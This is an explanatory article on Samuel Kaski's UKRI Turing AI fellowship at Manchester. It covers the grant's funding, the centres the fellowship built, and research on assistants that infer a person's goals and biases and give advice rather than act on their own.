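# Samuel Kaski's Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowship on human–AI collaboration

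## The award, its aims and what it built in Manchester

Samuel Kaski is a computer scientist who works on AI that helps people make decisions and design things, such as scientific experiments, when they cannot say exactly what they want. In 2021 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main research funder, gave him a five-year fellowship for this work at the University of Manchester, titled "Human-AI Research Teams: Steering AI in Experimental Design and Decision-Making". The team in the title is a person, such as a scientist or a doctor, and an AI assistant that has to infer the person's goal while it helps.

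Kaski's field is probabilistic machine learning, which the Centre for Science and Policy's *Professor Samuel Kaski* describes as probabilistic modelling and Bayesian inference. Programs that use these methods assign a probability to each possible explanation of their data and revise the probabilities as more data come in. He holds chairs at Manchester and at Aalto University in Finland. At the time of the award he was also research director of Manchester's Christabel Pankhurst Institute, which develops health technology, and director of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), which Aalto coordinates.

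### The award and the money

UKRI named Kaski on 30 July 2021 as one of the first five Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows. The others were Zoubin Ghahramani at Cambridge, Mirella Lapata at Edinburgh, and Philip Torr and Michael Wooldridge at Oxford. The scheme aims to bring leading AI researchers to Britain or keep them there. According to the UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* (2025), each fellow is to set up a centre of excellence, run a major research programme, train a team, and find enough other funding for the work to move towards sustainability by the end of the fellowship.

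The first five fellows shared £18 million. According to UKRI's announcement, which the University of Oxford reposted as *Global leaders named as Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows*, Kaski's project was awarded £4.4 million, the largest of the five sums. Its 17 partners pledged another £6.4 million, about two-fifths of what outside partners pledged to all five fellows. They include AstraZeneca, IBM, the Greater London Authority, the National Health Service and Aalto. UKRI did not break down the £6.4 million, and partners in such grants often contribute staff time or data instead of cash.

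The University of Manchester's *New Human-AI Research Teams could be the future of research* (2021) reported "a share of £4.4 million" from UKRI, in addition to contributions from its partners and the university itself, "totalling over £10 million". The word "share" suggests that Kaski received part of a £4.4 million pot, which UKRI's own list rules out. It is less clear what the £10 million covers. UKRI's grant and the partners' pledges together come to £10.8 million, so the figure could be the total for the whole project. FCAI instead treated it as separate from the grant, reporting "a good 5 million euros" from UKRI and over 10 million euros more from the university and its partners. That is also the more natural reading of Manchester's sentence, and if it is right, the university contributed at least a couple of million pounds of its own.

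FCAI's account also shows why it is hard to say what the fellowship paid for. The money went to Kaski in his Manchester post, but he stayed on at Aalto part-time and described the new project as being "as compatible to FCAI research as possible". The same group therefore worked on the same ideas in two countries, with money from several budgets. An acknowledgement of the UKRI grant, number EP/W002973/1, is better evidence that a paper came from the fellowship than Kaski's name on it, though other funders may have paid for part of the work.

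### The problem of the unstated goal

People who build a machine-learning system normally have to specify its goal. They usually do this with a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes (also called a utility function or, in drug design, an objective function). Kaski started from the premise that people often cannot write this rule down for difficult problems.

Both announcements used drug design as their example. By 2021 the best programs could already generate new candidate molecules if a chemist gave them a precise objective. Such a program repeatedly proposes molecules, scores them, and shifts its proposals towards those that scored well. If the chemist's rule rewards only tight binding to a disease protein, the search will favour the tightest binders it can find, including some that damage the liver and some that no laboratory could make. She can add a penalty for toxicity, but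 then she has to specify how much toxicity is too much and how much binding she would give up to avoid it. The search can still sacrifice any property she leaves out. According to the Manchester announcement, a system given an imperfect specification will "very cleverly produce results we do not want". A better search program does not solve this problem and may well make it worse, because it is better at finding molecules that satisfy the rule as written.

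Yet the same chemist would often reject one of these useless molecules on sight. She has what this literature calls a *tacit goal*, one that a person can act on or recognise but cannot fully state. UKRI also describes the desired outcome in such work as often "uncertain and evolving". At the start of a research project, the scientist may only partly know what she wants, and the results will change her mind. An evolving goal is harder to assist with than a tacit one that already exists to be discovered, because an assistant that settles too early on a half-formed goal could hold the scientist to a preference she has since dropped.

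Kaski proposed that the assistant learn about a person's goal from their behaviour. This requires a *user model*, which describes how the person's goal, knowledge and mental limits together produce their choices. The assistant can then use the model to infer which goals might explain a choice.

A toy case with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The assistant considers two explanations of what the chemist wants: she cares most about potency, or she cares most about ease of manufacture. It begins by giving each a probability of 0.5. Then it shows her two molecules, one potent but hard to make, the other weaker but easy to make. According to its user model, a chemist who cares most about manufacture would pick the easy molecule 80 per cent of the time, and a chemist who cares most about potency would still pick it 20 per cent of the time, through haste or a misjudgement. She picks the easy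 one. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observed choice, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

P(manufacture | easy one chosen) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The new probabilities, 0.8 for manufacture and 0.2 for potency, are the *posterior*, meaning the probabilities of the possible explanations after taking an observation into account. If she picks the easy molecule again in a similar comparison, the probability of manufacture rises to about 0.94.

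The inference depends heavily on the 80 and the 20. If the user model had assumed that chemists never slip, one click would have pushed the posterior to certainty, and the model could not have accounted for a later click the other way. It would have learned nothing from the clicks if it had assumed that chemists choose at random. An assistant with a poor model of how people choose will misjudge what they want, however good its mathematics, so user modelling is central to the research programme.

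The approach also needs a *human in the loop*, meaning a person who gives information or makes decisions while the system works. A chemist who writes a scoring rule and later collects a list of molecules is outside the loop. Kaski wanted the machine to take part in the ordinary cycle of research, where people design an experiment, interpret the result and decide what to measure next. Choosing the next experiment or measurement for what it is expected to teach or achieve is called experimental design, and statisticians could automate it long before 2021. Their methods also need someone to say what a good outcome is. The new part was having the assistant learn this during the experiments, while the person still made the decisions.

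### Where the methods were to be used

The plan named three areas of application. The first was diagnosis and treatment in personalised medicine, for which Manchester's example was radiotherapy for lung cancer. The doctor wants the treatment to be as effective as possible with as few side effects as possible, but these aims conflict. Measurements from earlier patients can help predict a treatment's effects, but they cannot determine how much harm is worth accepting in a particular patient for a better chance against the tumour. That judgement requires the doctor's expertise, much of which is tacit.

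The second area was synthetic biology and drug design, with the assistant guiding laboratory experiments. The third was digital twins, which are virtual copies of complex objects or systems that let people test changes before making them in reality. Manchester suggested twins of patients, buildings, a farm and a city, where planners could alter a road and see the effect on traffic and air quality. Such cases might come from the partners, which include the company Zero Carbon Farms, Greater Manchester's combined authority and London's authority.

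The University of Manchester lists four co-investigators on Kaski's fellowship. Robert Bristow is a cancer researcher, Patrick Cai a synthetic biologist, Niels Peek a specialist in health data, and Caroline Jay a computer scientist who studies how people use software. The group covered medicine and biology well but had no equally obvious specialist in digital twins.

### The centres in Manchester

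The Centre for AI Fundamentals (AI-FUN) is the centre of excellence that the scheme required. The university's record gives it the same start and end dates as the fellowship, but it was not formally launched until 20 April 2024, halfway through the five years (Centre for AI Fundamentals' *Previous AI News from the Centre*). Well before then, Kaski was advertising a "New Centre for Fundamentals of AI", with several new faculty members on their way, in a recruitment call circulated by the International Society for Bayesian Analysis (ISBA). By March 2026 the university's record of the centre listed about forty people, 18 of them doctoral students.

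Kaski's second institution in Manchester is a unit of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, which links leading AI groups through local units. Kaski already directed the Helsinki unit. FCAI's *ELLIS Unit Helsinki expands its base and grows its activities* (December 2021) introduced the Manchester unit as Helsinki's twin. According to ELLIS's *Manchester*, the unit's aims include strengthening machine learning at the university through new recruitment and bringing results into healthcare through the Pankhurst Institute. The unit also runs a yearly summer school on machine learning for healthcare and biology, and scheduled the fourth for July 2026.

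In *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows*, a notice about three later recipients, UKRI credits Kaski with establishing, as a fellow, "the Centre for AI Fundamentals, as well as AI-FUN and ELLIS Unit Manchester". AI-FUN and the Centre for AI Fundamentals are the same institution.

The centre is much broader than the fellowship. It holds that working with people is itself a fundamental problem for AI and should not wait until a system is finished, which is very close to Kaski's own position. But its members also study the mathematics of uncertainty and prove theorems about how neural networks train, and little of that work involves inferring people's goals. Some of its researchers work on other grants. The centre announced two new postdoctoral researchers in November 2024. Haripriya Harikumar came to work on the fellowship, and Andi Zhang on a separate national project on generative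 models. The scheme's centres were meant to outlive their first grant, so this is a good sign, but it also makes the centre's list of publications a poor guide to what the fellowship produced.

The job adverts are more informative about the fellowship itself. Kaski's early call offered places for doctoral students, postdocs and research fellows, most to be filled at once and some in later years. He sought expertise in user modelling, experimental design and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour), among other subjects. Recruitment continued almost to the end of the fellowship. In July 2025 the university advertised two fellowship posts, both ending on 30 September 2026 (University of Manchester's *Research Associate or Research Fellow In Machine Learning (2 Posts Available)* (2025)), which left anyone appointed little more than a year. Three more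 followed in November, with a closing date of 1 December 2025, according to the Centre for AI Fundamentals' *AI News*. The research topics were still automatic experimental design, user modelling and sequential decision-making, with and without a human in the loop.

Kaski's own notice that month, *Postdocs/research fellows in probabilistic machine learning, DL December 1, 2025*, had a different emphasis. It advertised posts in Helsinki and Manchester together and named the fellowship as one of three sources of money, alongside the European Research Council and a European project called ELLIOT. The topics were collaborative machine learning, multimodal foundation models (large general-purpose models trained on several kinds of data), and machine learning that is reliable in *out-of-distribution* cases (those unlike the training data). Neither of the last two had featured in the 2021 announcements,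 although an assistant meant for new science will often meet unfamiliar cases.

### The end of the grant

The university lists the project as running from 1 October 2021 to 30 September 2026, so its scheduled term is over, but the group has carried on. In June 2026 it advertised two further posts under Kaski, one for a year and one for two, with work that was to include "new principles of AI assistance" (University of Manchester's *Research Associate or Research Fellow In Machine Learning (2 Posts Available)* (2026)). Both contracts run past September 2026. The advert does not name the fellowship, and one of Kaski's other grants could equally be funding the posts, so they are not evidence that UKRI extended the fellowship. The university's project listing, which dates from before the end date, includes no extension or final report. The wider scheme is still making awards, and two Oxford academics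 received Turing AI Fellowships in November 2026 (University of Oxford's *New Turing AI Fellows will help strengthen the UK's AI capability* (2026)).

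## How the assistant models the person it helps

The user model in the two-molecule example was just a pair of numbers, so the chemist's mistakes were random. Real people's mistakes are less random. People forget things, avoid unfamiliar options, plan only a few steps ahead, and react to what they think the assistant is trying to do.

In *Modeling needs user modeling*, Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2023) say a better model would have to represent a person who plans towards a goal but compares only some of the options because their mental capacity is limited. The model would also have to represent that the person forms a view of what the assistant is trying to do, and accepts a suggestion only if it seems useful for their own goal.

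### Four levels of user model

The article grades user models from level 0 to level 3, an idea it takes from behavioural game theory, which ranks players by how deeply they reason about one another.

A drug-design assistant with a level 0 model treats the chemist as a passive source of data with no goal. It suggests whichever changes to a molecule score best under its own rule. According to the article, most systems in use in 2023 worked this way, especially recommender systems.

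At level 1, the assistant models the chemist as having a goal and tries to infer it. If she keeps passing over potent molecules that are hard to make, the assistant can start proposing easier ones. But a level 1 model leaves out what she thinks of the assistant, so the assistant cannot predict that she will reject a good suggestion because she does not see the point of it.

A level 2 model also includes her view of the assistant as pursuing a goal of its own. This lets the assistant predict how a suggestion will look to her and present it accordingly, for instance by drawing the molecule to show her why the change helps.

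At level 3 the user also knows that the assistant treats her choices as evidence of her goal, so she may choose in order to influence what it does next. The article's example is a viewer who clicks "like" partly to influence which videos come next. A chemist might likewise reject a good molecule to steer the assistant away from a chemical family. A lower-level assistant would wrongly conclude that she disliked that molecule's properties, while a level 3 assistant could recognise that she was steering it.

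Limited mental capacity matters from level 1 upwards, wherever the assistant infers a person's goal from their choices, so it is not a separate level. Çelikok and his co-authors rely on *computational rationality*, the theory that people choose as well as their limited attention, memory and computation allow. For example, a chemist who knows one family of molecules well may improve it in small steps and never look at a different family that contains a better candidate. An assistant that assumed unlimited search would infer that she dislikes the other family. An assistant with a computationally rational model would allow that she may never have considered it.

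### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, but several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes none of the choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a more serious ambiguity. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the "planner", the procedure that turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases, meaning systematic departures from the choices that would best serve their goal. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

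An invented example shows the difficulty. Molecule X scores 9 for potency and 2 for ease of manufacture, and molecule Y scores 6 and 7. One chemist values potency and ease equally and judges both without bias, so she adds the scores, gets 11 for X and 13 for Y, and picks Y. Another chemist cares only about potency, but she overestimates how promising each molecule is by exactly its ease score. She also arrives at 11 and 13 and picks Y. The two will agree on every other pair of molecules as well, so watching them for longer will not tell them apart. They still need different help, because Y is the right choice for the first chemist but the second would be better off with X.

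In the extreme case, a person's goal is the exact reverse of the one they seem to have, and they always pick the worst option by their own standards. The two reversals cancel, so the pair (−p, −R) predicts the same behaviour as (p, R).

Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, and some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person has no preferences and just happens to behave this way. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann offer qualitative arguments for this claim about realistic accounts, but it remains a conjecture, and their formal results on simplicity assume that it is measured in a reasonable programming language. The example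 of the two chemists needs neither assumption. They conclude that an assistant needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which it cannot learn from behaviour.

Çelikok and colleagues accept the result and propose to take the missing knowledge from cognitive science, psychology and research on how people use computers. If experiments have established how memory fades or how people weigh delayed rewards, the assistant can exclude planners that no human has, and then has only a few unknown quantities to infer for each person. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted that computational rationality could supply such knowledge. They thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice, and objected that explaining biases as good adaptations to an ancestral environment assumes that people want roughly what evolution favours.

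The proposal also has an acknowledged drawback, which is that a simpler family of models is easier to learn but more likely to be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how much damage a wrong model can do. One of their theorems concerns the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts the longer a person has to wait for it. However small the error in the assumed discount rate, the inferred reward function can end up about 0.5 away from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, a distance they call very large. The theorem covers the three standard models of behaviour in the field and needs so few assumptions that new models will probably share the problem. But it describes the worst case, and they also cite experiments in which making the model more accurate did reduce the error. The theorem therefore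 rules out a guarantee that a nearly right user model gives a nearly right goal, but doesn't show how often the inference goes badly wrong in practice.

### Making the inference fast enough

Even a good user model is of little use if the assistant needs days to apply it. Realistic models are usually simulators, programs that generate the behavior of a person with a given goal and limits. Most have no formula for the probability of a particular click, so to find out which goal and limits explain the click, the computer has to run the simulator with many settings and compare the results with what the person did. In an earlier study of how people search a drop-down menu, researchers gave each inference method 700 hours of processor time to estimate the settings behind one set of observations, and the methods had probably still not converged.

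In *Differentiable User Models* (2022), Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski moved nearly all of this work to before the assistant meets the user by training a neural network on about 1,000 simulated users. At each training step, they simulated a random user on a random task, gave the network part of the resulting behaviour and trained it to predict the rest. The first part of the network condenses the observed behaviour into a short numerical summary, with a measure of uncertainty, and the second part predicts the next action from that summary. Inference for a new user then takes one quick pass through the network. The drawback is that the summary is not in readable terms, so the network can predict a user's next action without identifying a goal or a memory limit that a person could check.

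They ran three experiments, all with simulated users. In the first, simulated walkers moved around a ten-by-ten grid with a reward on one square and a penalty on another. The network could not see where the reward was or how each walker planned. Its best version predicted the walkers' moves almost as well as an "oracle" that knew each walker's true settings. In one illustrated case, two walks were enough to locate the reward to within two squares. The network could separate goal from planning here because every walker it had trained on was trying to reach the reward, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say an assistant needs.

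The second experiment used the menu-search simulator, which models a person's eye movements as they look for an item. The network predicted 93.7 per cent of a user's actions correctly with no data on that user, 95.3 per cent after one search and 95.5 per cent after five. The oracle reached 97.0 per cent, and a predictor that treated everyone as the average user reached 92.1 per cent. Knowing the individual therefore added only about three percentage points, probably because most of the simulated users used similar strategies.

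Hämäläinen and his co-authors also tested a wrong user model by training the network on a simulator that sent about 35 per cent of eye movements to random wrong places. Accuracy after nine searches fell to 86.5 per cent, and mixing in an equal amount of correct data brought it back to 90.2 per cent. The faulty simulator was still worth using when they had correct data from fewer than 200 users. These results are encouraging, but the simulated errors were random. Systematic errors are the harder case, since human biases are systematic by definition, and the paper leaves them to later work.

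In the third experiment, an assistant watched a simulated user search one submenu, inferred what the user was looking for, and suggested where to look next.

| Assistant | Search time (seconds) | Time saved | Computing time per action (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.774 | – | – |
| MAML | 4.089 | 14.3% | 1,175 |
| Reptile | 3.973 | 16.8% | 1,053 |
| Transformer | 2.918 | 38.8% | 1.1 |
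| Hämäläinen's network | 2.590 | 45.7% | 8.5 |
| Assistant told the target | 2.577 | 46.0% | – |

MAML and Reptile retrain a network slightly for each user. The retraining took more than a second per action, while users acted about every 300 milliseconds, so the help came too late. The new network saved almost as much time as an assistant that was given the answer. However, the test conditions were favourable, because the training and test users came from the same kind of simulator, and a real person would depart from that simulator in ways that nobody had programmed.

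### Inferring a person's limits and working around them

Once an assistant has inferred a bias, it can try to compensate for it. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies this in "centaurs", teams of one person and one AI that act as a single decision-maker. The AI proposes an action, and the person either lets it go ahead or overrides it. Overriding takes effort, so the person tolerates small disagreements and steps in over large ones. The AI starts without knowing how biased the person is or how much effort overriding takes them, and infers both from the overrides.

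In the first test, a simulated person wants to eat at a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The person discounts delayed rewards hyperbolically, dividing a reward's value by 1 + γt, where t is the delay and γ measures impatience. As an invented example, suppose that γ is 1, the vegan meal is worth 10, the doughnut is worth 5, and the restaurant is three steps beyond the shop. Five steps from the shop, the doughnut's discounted value is 5/6 (about 0.83) and the meal's is 10/9 (about 1.11), so the person heads for the restaurant. One step from the shop, the values are 2.5 for the doughnut and 2.0 for the meal, so the person stops for the doughnut. The preference would never flip under the exponential discounting that standard AI systems use, which multiplies the value by the same factor for each step of delay.

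At first the AI tried the shortest route, and the person took over at the doughnut shop. It then learned to avoid the shop by taking a detour two steps longer, which the person allowed because saving two steps was not worth the effort of overriding the AI. The detour helped only when overriding took moderate effort. If overriding took almost no effort, the person always got the doughnut, and if it took enough, the AI could drive straight past the shop.

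The AI knew the person's ranking of the restaurants from the start and had to infer only the impatience and the cost of overriding. Çelikok and his co-authors had decided in advance that the vegan meal was the goal and the doughnut was a lapse. Someone who likes doughnuts more when they are close by would take the same route, and the detour would be a mistake for that person.

In a second test, the simulated person overestimated the risk of failure. Every move on a small grid had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, but the person put the chance at 55 per cent for straight moves and 100 per cent for diagonal ones. The AI inferred these beliefs within about 10 of the 100 steps. The pair then did consistently better than the person alone, and better than an AI that ignored the person's beliefs. When the experimenters gave the false beliefs to the AI instead, it learned to behave sensibly from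 the person's overrides.

In both tests the person and the AI agreed on where they were and what was around them. The paper also analyses a case in which they disagree, but reports no experiment on it. A rover has to collect good rocks and can test them from a distance with a sensor. The AI knows that the sensor is accurate, but the person believes it is poor. A good reading therefore convinces the AI but barely changes the mind of the person, who refuses to let the rover collect the rock. The AI can repeat the measurement until the person is convinced, but every measurement takes time, and persuasion may take longer than driving to each rock. In such cases the AI may do better to go along with the person's belief, even though it has good reason to think that belief is false.

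The group later studied memory. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated a walker that sees an object in one room of a maze and must then turn towards the exit marked with the same object. At each step, the walker has some chance of forgetting the object. With perfect memory, it goes straight to the exit. At a 40 per cent chance of forgetting, it lingers to look again. At 70 per cent, it turns back to check, and with no memory at all, it guesses without looking.

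In under 100 steps, an assistant that watched these walkers could closely estimate their chance of forgetting. Early on it had trouble telling a 40 per cent chance from a 60 per cent chance, because the two produce similar behaviour. It learned to leave walkers with good memories alone, give hints to moderately forgetful ones, and tell the most forgetful which way to go. As in the doughnut test, the assistant already knew the goal. It also knew the correct form of the memory model and had only one number to estimate, so the test avoided both the ambiguity between goals and biases and the risk of a wrong model. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026), by the same three authors, studies another limit, how large a proposed change a person can evaluate, again with simulated users.

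The group's four technical papers described here all credit the fellowship's grant, alongside Finnish and European funders.

### Language models as simulated users

In 2022 researchers had to build a simulator by hand for each task. Language models can now simulate a user in ordinary desktop software, though they are not naturally good at imitating people's limits. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) describes a "superuser" effect, in which the model has more knowledge than an average person and gives overly perfect responses. The paper recommends combining language models with explicit models of memory, attention and decision-making.

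*COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026), a system from researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, simulates a user by giving a language model separate components for perception, memory, intentions and states such as frustration. An experimenter can edit one component and watch the behaviour change. The simulated user needed six inputs to find the file manager when its memory was empty, but only one when it had knowledge of the icons.

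Chi and her co-authors also compared the system with recordings of real people, which none of the experiments described above from Kaski's group did. It exactly matched 59.8 per cent of 1,208 recorded actions, while a computer-use agent told only to act like a user matched 53.7 per cent. The simulated states were less convincing. They rose and fell together much as people's self-reported states do, but they often affected behaviour too strongly or too weakly.

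A simulator this broad could in principle train a network like Hämäläinen's for tasks nobody has modelled by hand. But it gets two in five actions wrong, and a network trained on it would learn its mistakes.

Another approach is to ask people about their goals as well as watching them. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues propose that workplace AI systems keep an explicit record of a person's goals, from the immediate task to its larger purpose. The system would infer some goals and the person would write others, and the record would show which ones the person had endorsed. It would change as the work went on, which suits research, where goals evolve, better than inferring them once at the start. The proposal has not yet been tested in a working system.

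Molinaro and colleagues hold that inference alone cannot fully reveal what someone wants, which fits the result about goals and biases. A chemist who reads "prefers molecules that are easy to make" in her record can reply that this is only a habit, which adds information that her choices did not contain. Her reply can also be wrong. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people left out objectives that they later recognised as important. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people are partly blind to their own biases and describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions.

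## Why the assistant advises and the person decides

Kaski's group mostly favours *advice*, in which the assistant makes a suggestion and the person acts, over *automation*, in which the assistant acts itself. When an assistant misjudges a person's goal, the damage depends on who acts on the guess.

### The case for advice

In *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design*, De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski (2021) wrote that AI for designers should "cooperate, not automate". Their designers include engineers, drug chemists and, in the running example, someone planning a day out in a foreign city. The traveller's goal evolves, as a scientist's does, because she learns how many museums are too many only by drafting a trip and looking at it. Most design tools require users to specify the goal first, when she knows least about it. A program could instead learn her goal by asking questions, but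 De Peuter and colleagues point out that a complicated goal can take hundreds of questions, and that these methods generally assume the goal stays the same.

They also argue that a person who makes every change herself keeps control. She can correct a misunderstanding immediately and is free to try things out. The assistant also benefits, because good suggestions help her work more effectively, and her choices then show more clearly what she wants.

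De Peuter and his co-authors tested the idea on 200 randomly generated simulated designers, who planned better day trips and improved them faster when they received recommendations. The paper acknowledges only Finnish funding, so it is background to the fellowship rather than part of its output.

### How the assistant chooses a suggestion

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) is the fellowship's main paper on advice. De Peuter and Kaski credit the UKRI grant alongside Finnish funders. "Zero-shot" means that the assistant starts with no record of this person working on this kind of problem. It is given the possible actions and what they lead to, but not the person's goal or biases, so it starts with a range of possibilities for each.

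In every round, the assistant suggests one action, such as adding the Louvre to the trip. The person takes that action or a different one. The assistant observes the choice, updates the probabilities it assigns to the person's possible goals and biases, and plans its next suggestion.

The update requires a user model that predicts how people respond to advice. In De Peuter and Kaski's model, the person first thinks of an action of their own and then compares it with the suggestion. They switch to the suggestion with probability

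P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(advised) − Q(own))))

Q(advised) is the value the person places on the suggested action, including what they expect to follow from it, and Q(own) is the value they place on their own idea. Both are the person's estimates, so they include any mistakes the person makes about the problem. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the option they value more. If β is zero, they are equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows, they come closer to always picking the one they value more.

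Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 2 and the assistant suggests a distant museum. It considers three equally likely explanations of the traveller. If she likes museums, switching would gain her 1, and she refuses with probability 0.12. If she dislikes them, switching would cost her 1, and she refuses with probability 0.88. She might also like museums but never consider distant places, in which case she is certain to refuse. She refuses, and Bayes' rule gives:

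| Explanation | Before | Chance of refusing | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes museums | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Dislikes museums | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Likes museums, never considers distant places | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The two explanations in which she likes museums still have a combined probability of 0.56. If the assistant had considered only the first two explanations, the refusal would have cut the probability that she likes museums from 0.5 to 0.12, and the assistant might have stopped suggesting museums to someone who enjoys them.

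The assistant would learn almost nothing from suggesting a second distant museum, because another refusal would only move the 0.56 to 0.57. Suggesting a nearby museum is a much better test. If she accepts, the probability that she likes museums rises to 0.90, and if she refuses, it falls to 0.15.

The assistant finds such suggestions by simulation. It picks one possible person at random, weighted by its current probabilities, simulates how that person would respond to a suggestion and a follow-up, and records the reward. In the day-trip experiment it did this 750,000 times for each plan. A suggestion scores well if it improves the trip directly or if the person's response improves later advice. Each simulated trip took about ten hours of processor time, which is far too long for a real traveller.

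A person may also refuse a good suggestion because checking it is too much work. Zhu and colleagues added this to the acceptance rule by subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of the change. For example, the person will probably refuse a change worth 4 points if its penalty is 4.5. They proved that, if the penalty eventually outgrows the value of larger changes, the suggestion that reveals most about the person's limit on checking is one the person will probably refuse. In simulations where large changes were hard to check, their assistant reached the user's preferred goal 51.5 per cent of the time, against 21.5 per cent for one that inferred the same limits but did not plan ahead. The advantage disappeared when changes were easier to check. Real users might lose patience with suggestions made partly to see whether they would refuse.

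### Advice against automation in simulation

De Peuter and Kaski tested their assistant on two tasks. In the first, simulated travellers chose from 100 sights for a trip of at most 12 hours. The travellers differed in their interests and how much they would pay. About half had an anchoring bias, which made them reluctant to make large changes to a design, and would not consider adding a sight more than 500 metres from their current route.

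The comparison included travellers planning without help and three kinds of automation. One program observed the traveller planning for a while and then took over. Another first asked her to choose between pairs of trips. The third acted by default but could return control to her for a step when it was uncertain.

Over 75 runs, advice produced significantly better trips than all of these from 18 interactions onwards, counting each action or answer from the traveller as one interaction. It started slowly because the trip began empty and only the traveller could add to it. A version of the assistant that could also change the trip directly was ahead of the same baselines from 8 interactions. It could add distant sights that an anchored traveller would have refused.

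The advising assistant identified whether a traveller had the bias with 95 per cent accuracy after two interactions. Versions that assumed every traveller had the bias, or that none did, performed significantly worse than it after 11 interactions.

In the second task, a simulated manager decided how much of three products to make at each of 50 steps. Unsold stock cost money to store, and running out lost future business. The managers were optimistic or pessimistic about demand to varying degrees. The mean rewards over 20 runs were:

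| Arrangement | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Advice | 185.5 |
| Advice plus automation | 175.0 |
| Automation after watching the manager for 10 steps | 165.6 |
| Automation that could hand back control | 163.1 |
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Automation told the true goal | 187.6 |

Advice performed within about 1 per cent of automation that knew the goal. De Peuter and Kaski write in their abstract that combining advice with automation outperforms advice alone. That holds for the day trips, and for the inventory task when the manager has time for only some of the 50 decisions. Over the full 50 steps, advice alone did significantly better. The combined assistant could have given only advice, so with perfect planning and the right probabilities it would have done at least as well on average. It probably acted on some wrong guesses that a manager would have rejected.

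De Peuter and Kaski give a similar explanation for why advice did better than automation in the day trips. When the advising assistant misjudged the traveller's goal, the traveller could ignore its suggestion and leave the trip unchanged, whereas an automated assistant would have carried out its mistake. The advising assistant also estimated the goal slightly better than the automated ones did, but De Peuter and Kaski thought the difference too small to account for the result.

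This explanation depends on how the simulated people behaved. They all followed the switching rule, and the assistant used the same rule to predict them. In the day trips, the simulated travellers were also ten times as sensitive to differences in value when judging a suggestion as when thinking of an action themselves. The experiments therefore show that advice works well for people who are good at recognising bad advice, but they do not show that real people are good at this.

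### When the assistant acts too

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known alternative. A person and a robot both act and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Both therefore do better when the person teaches the goal and the robot learns it.

In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Without the robot, she would make two staples. If she did the same with the robot, and it knew nothing else about her preferences, it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

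In De Peuter and Kaski's user model, the person does no such teaching, because they respond to advice by a fixed rule. The assistant infers the person's biases as it goes along, as far as their behaviour reveals them, whereas Hadfield-Menell's robot has to know them beforehand. The larger difference is in control. De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski objected in 2021 that a robot as autonomous as Hadfield-Menell's forces the person to watch it closely and correct its mistakes.

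The inventory experiment is only weak evidence against cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. De Peuter and Kaski represented that method with automation that could hand back control, but in this task it never did. In the original game, the person and the robot both act at every step.

A later system shows that this approach can help real people. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft without showing it the plans. There were more than 10^400 possible goals. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An expert human helper scored 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate such experts scored 1.7. When the assistant built the walls too high and the person broke one extra block, it removed the others.

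This is better evidence that an assistant can help real people than De Peuter and Kaski's simulations provide. But automation is less risky in Minecraft than in medicine, because a misplaced block is easy to see and takes one action to remove, while a doctor cannot take back a dose of radiation. The case for advice is strongest where mistakes do serious harm or are hard to reverse, provided that the person notices them in time.

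### Whether people reject bad advice

De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that advice is safe only if the person is likely to reject bad suggestions. Even experts often fail to do so. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

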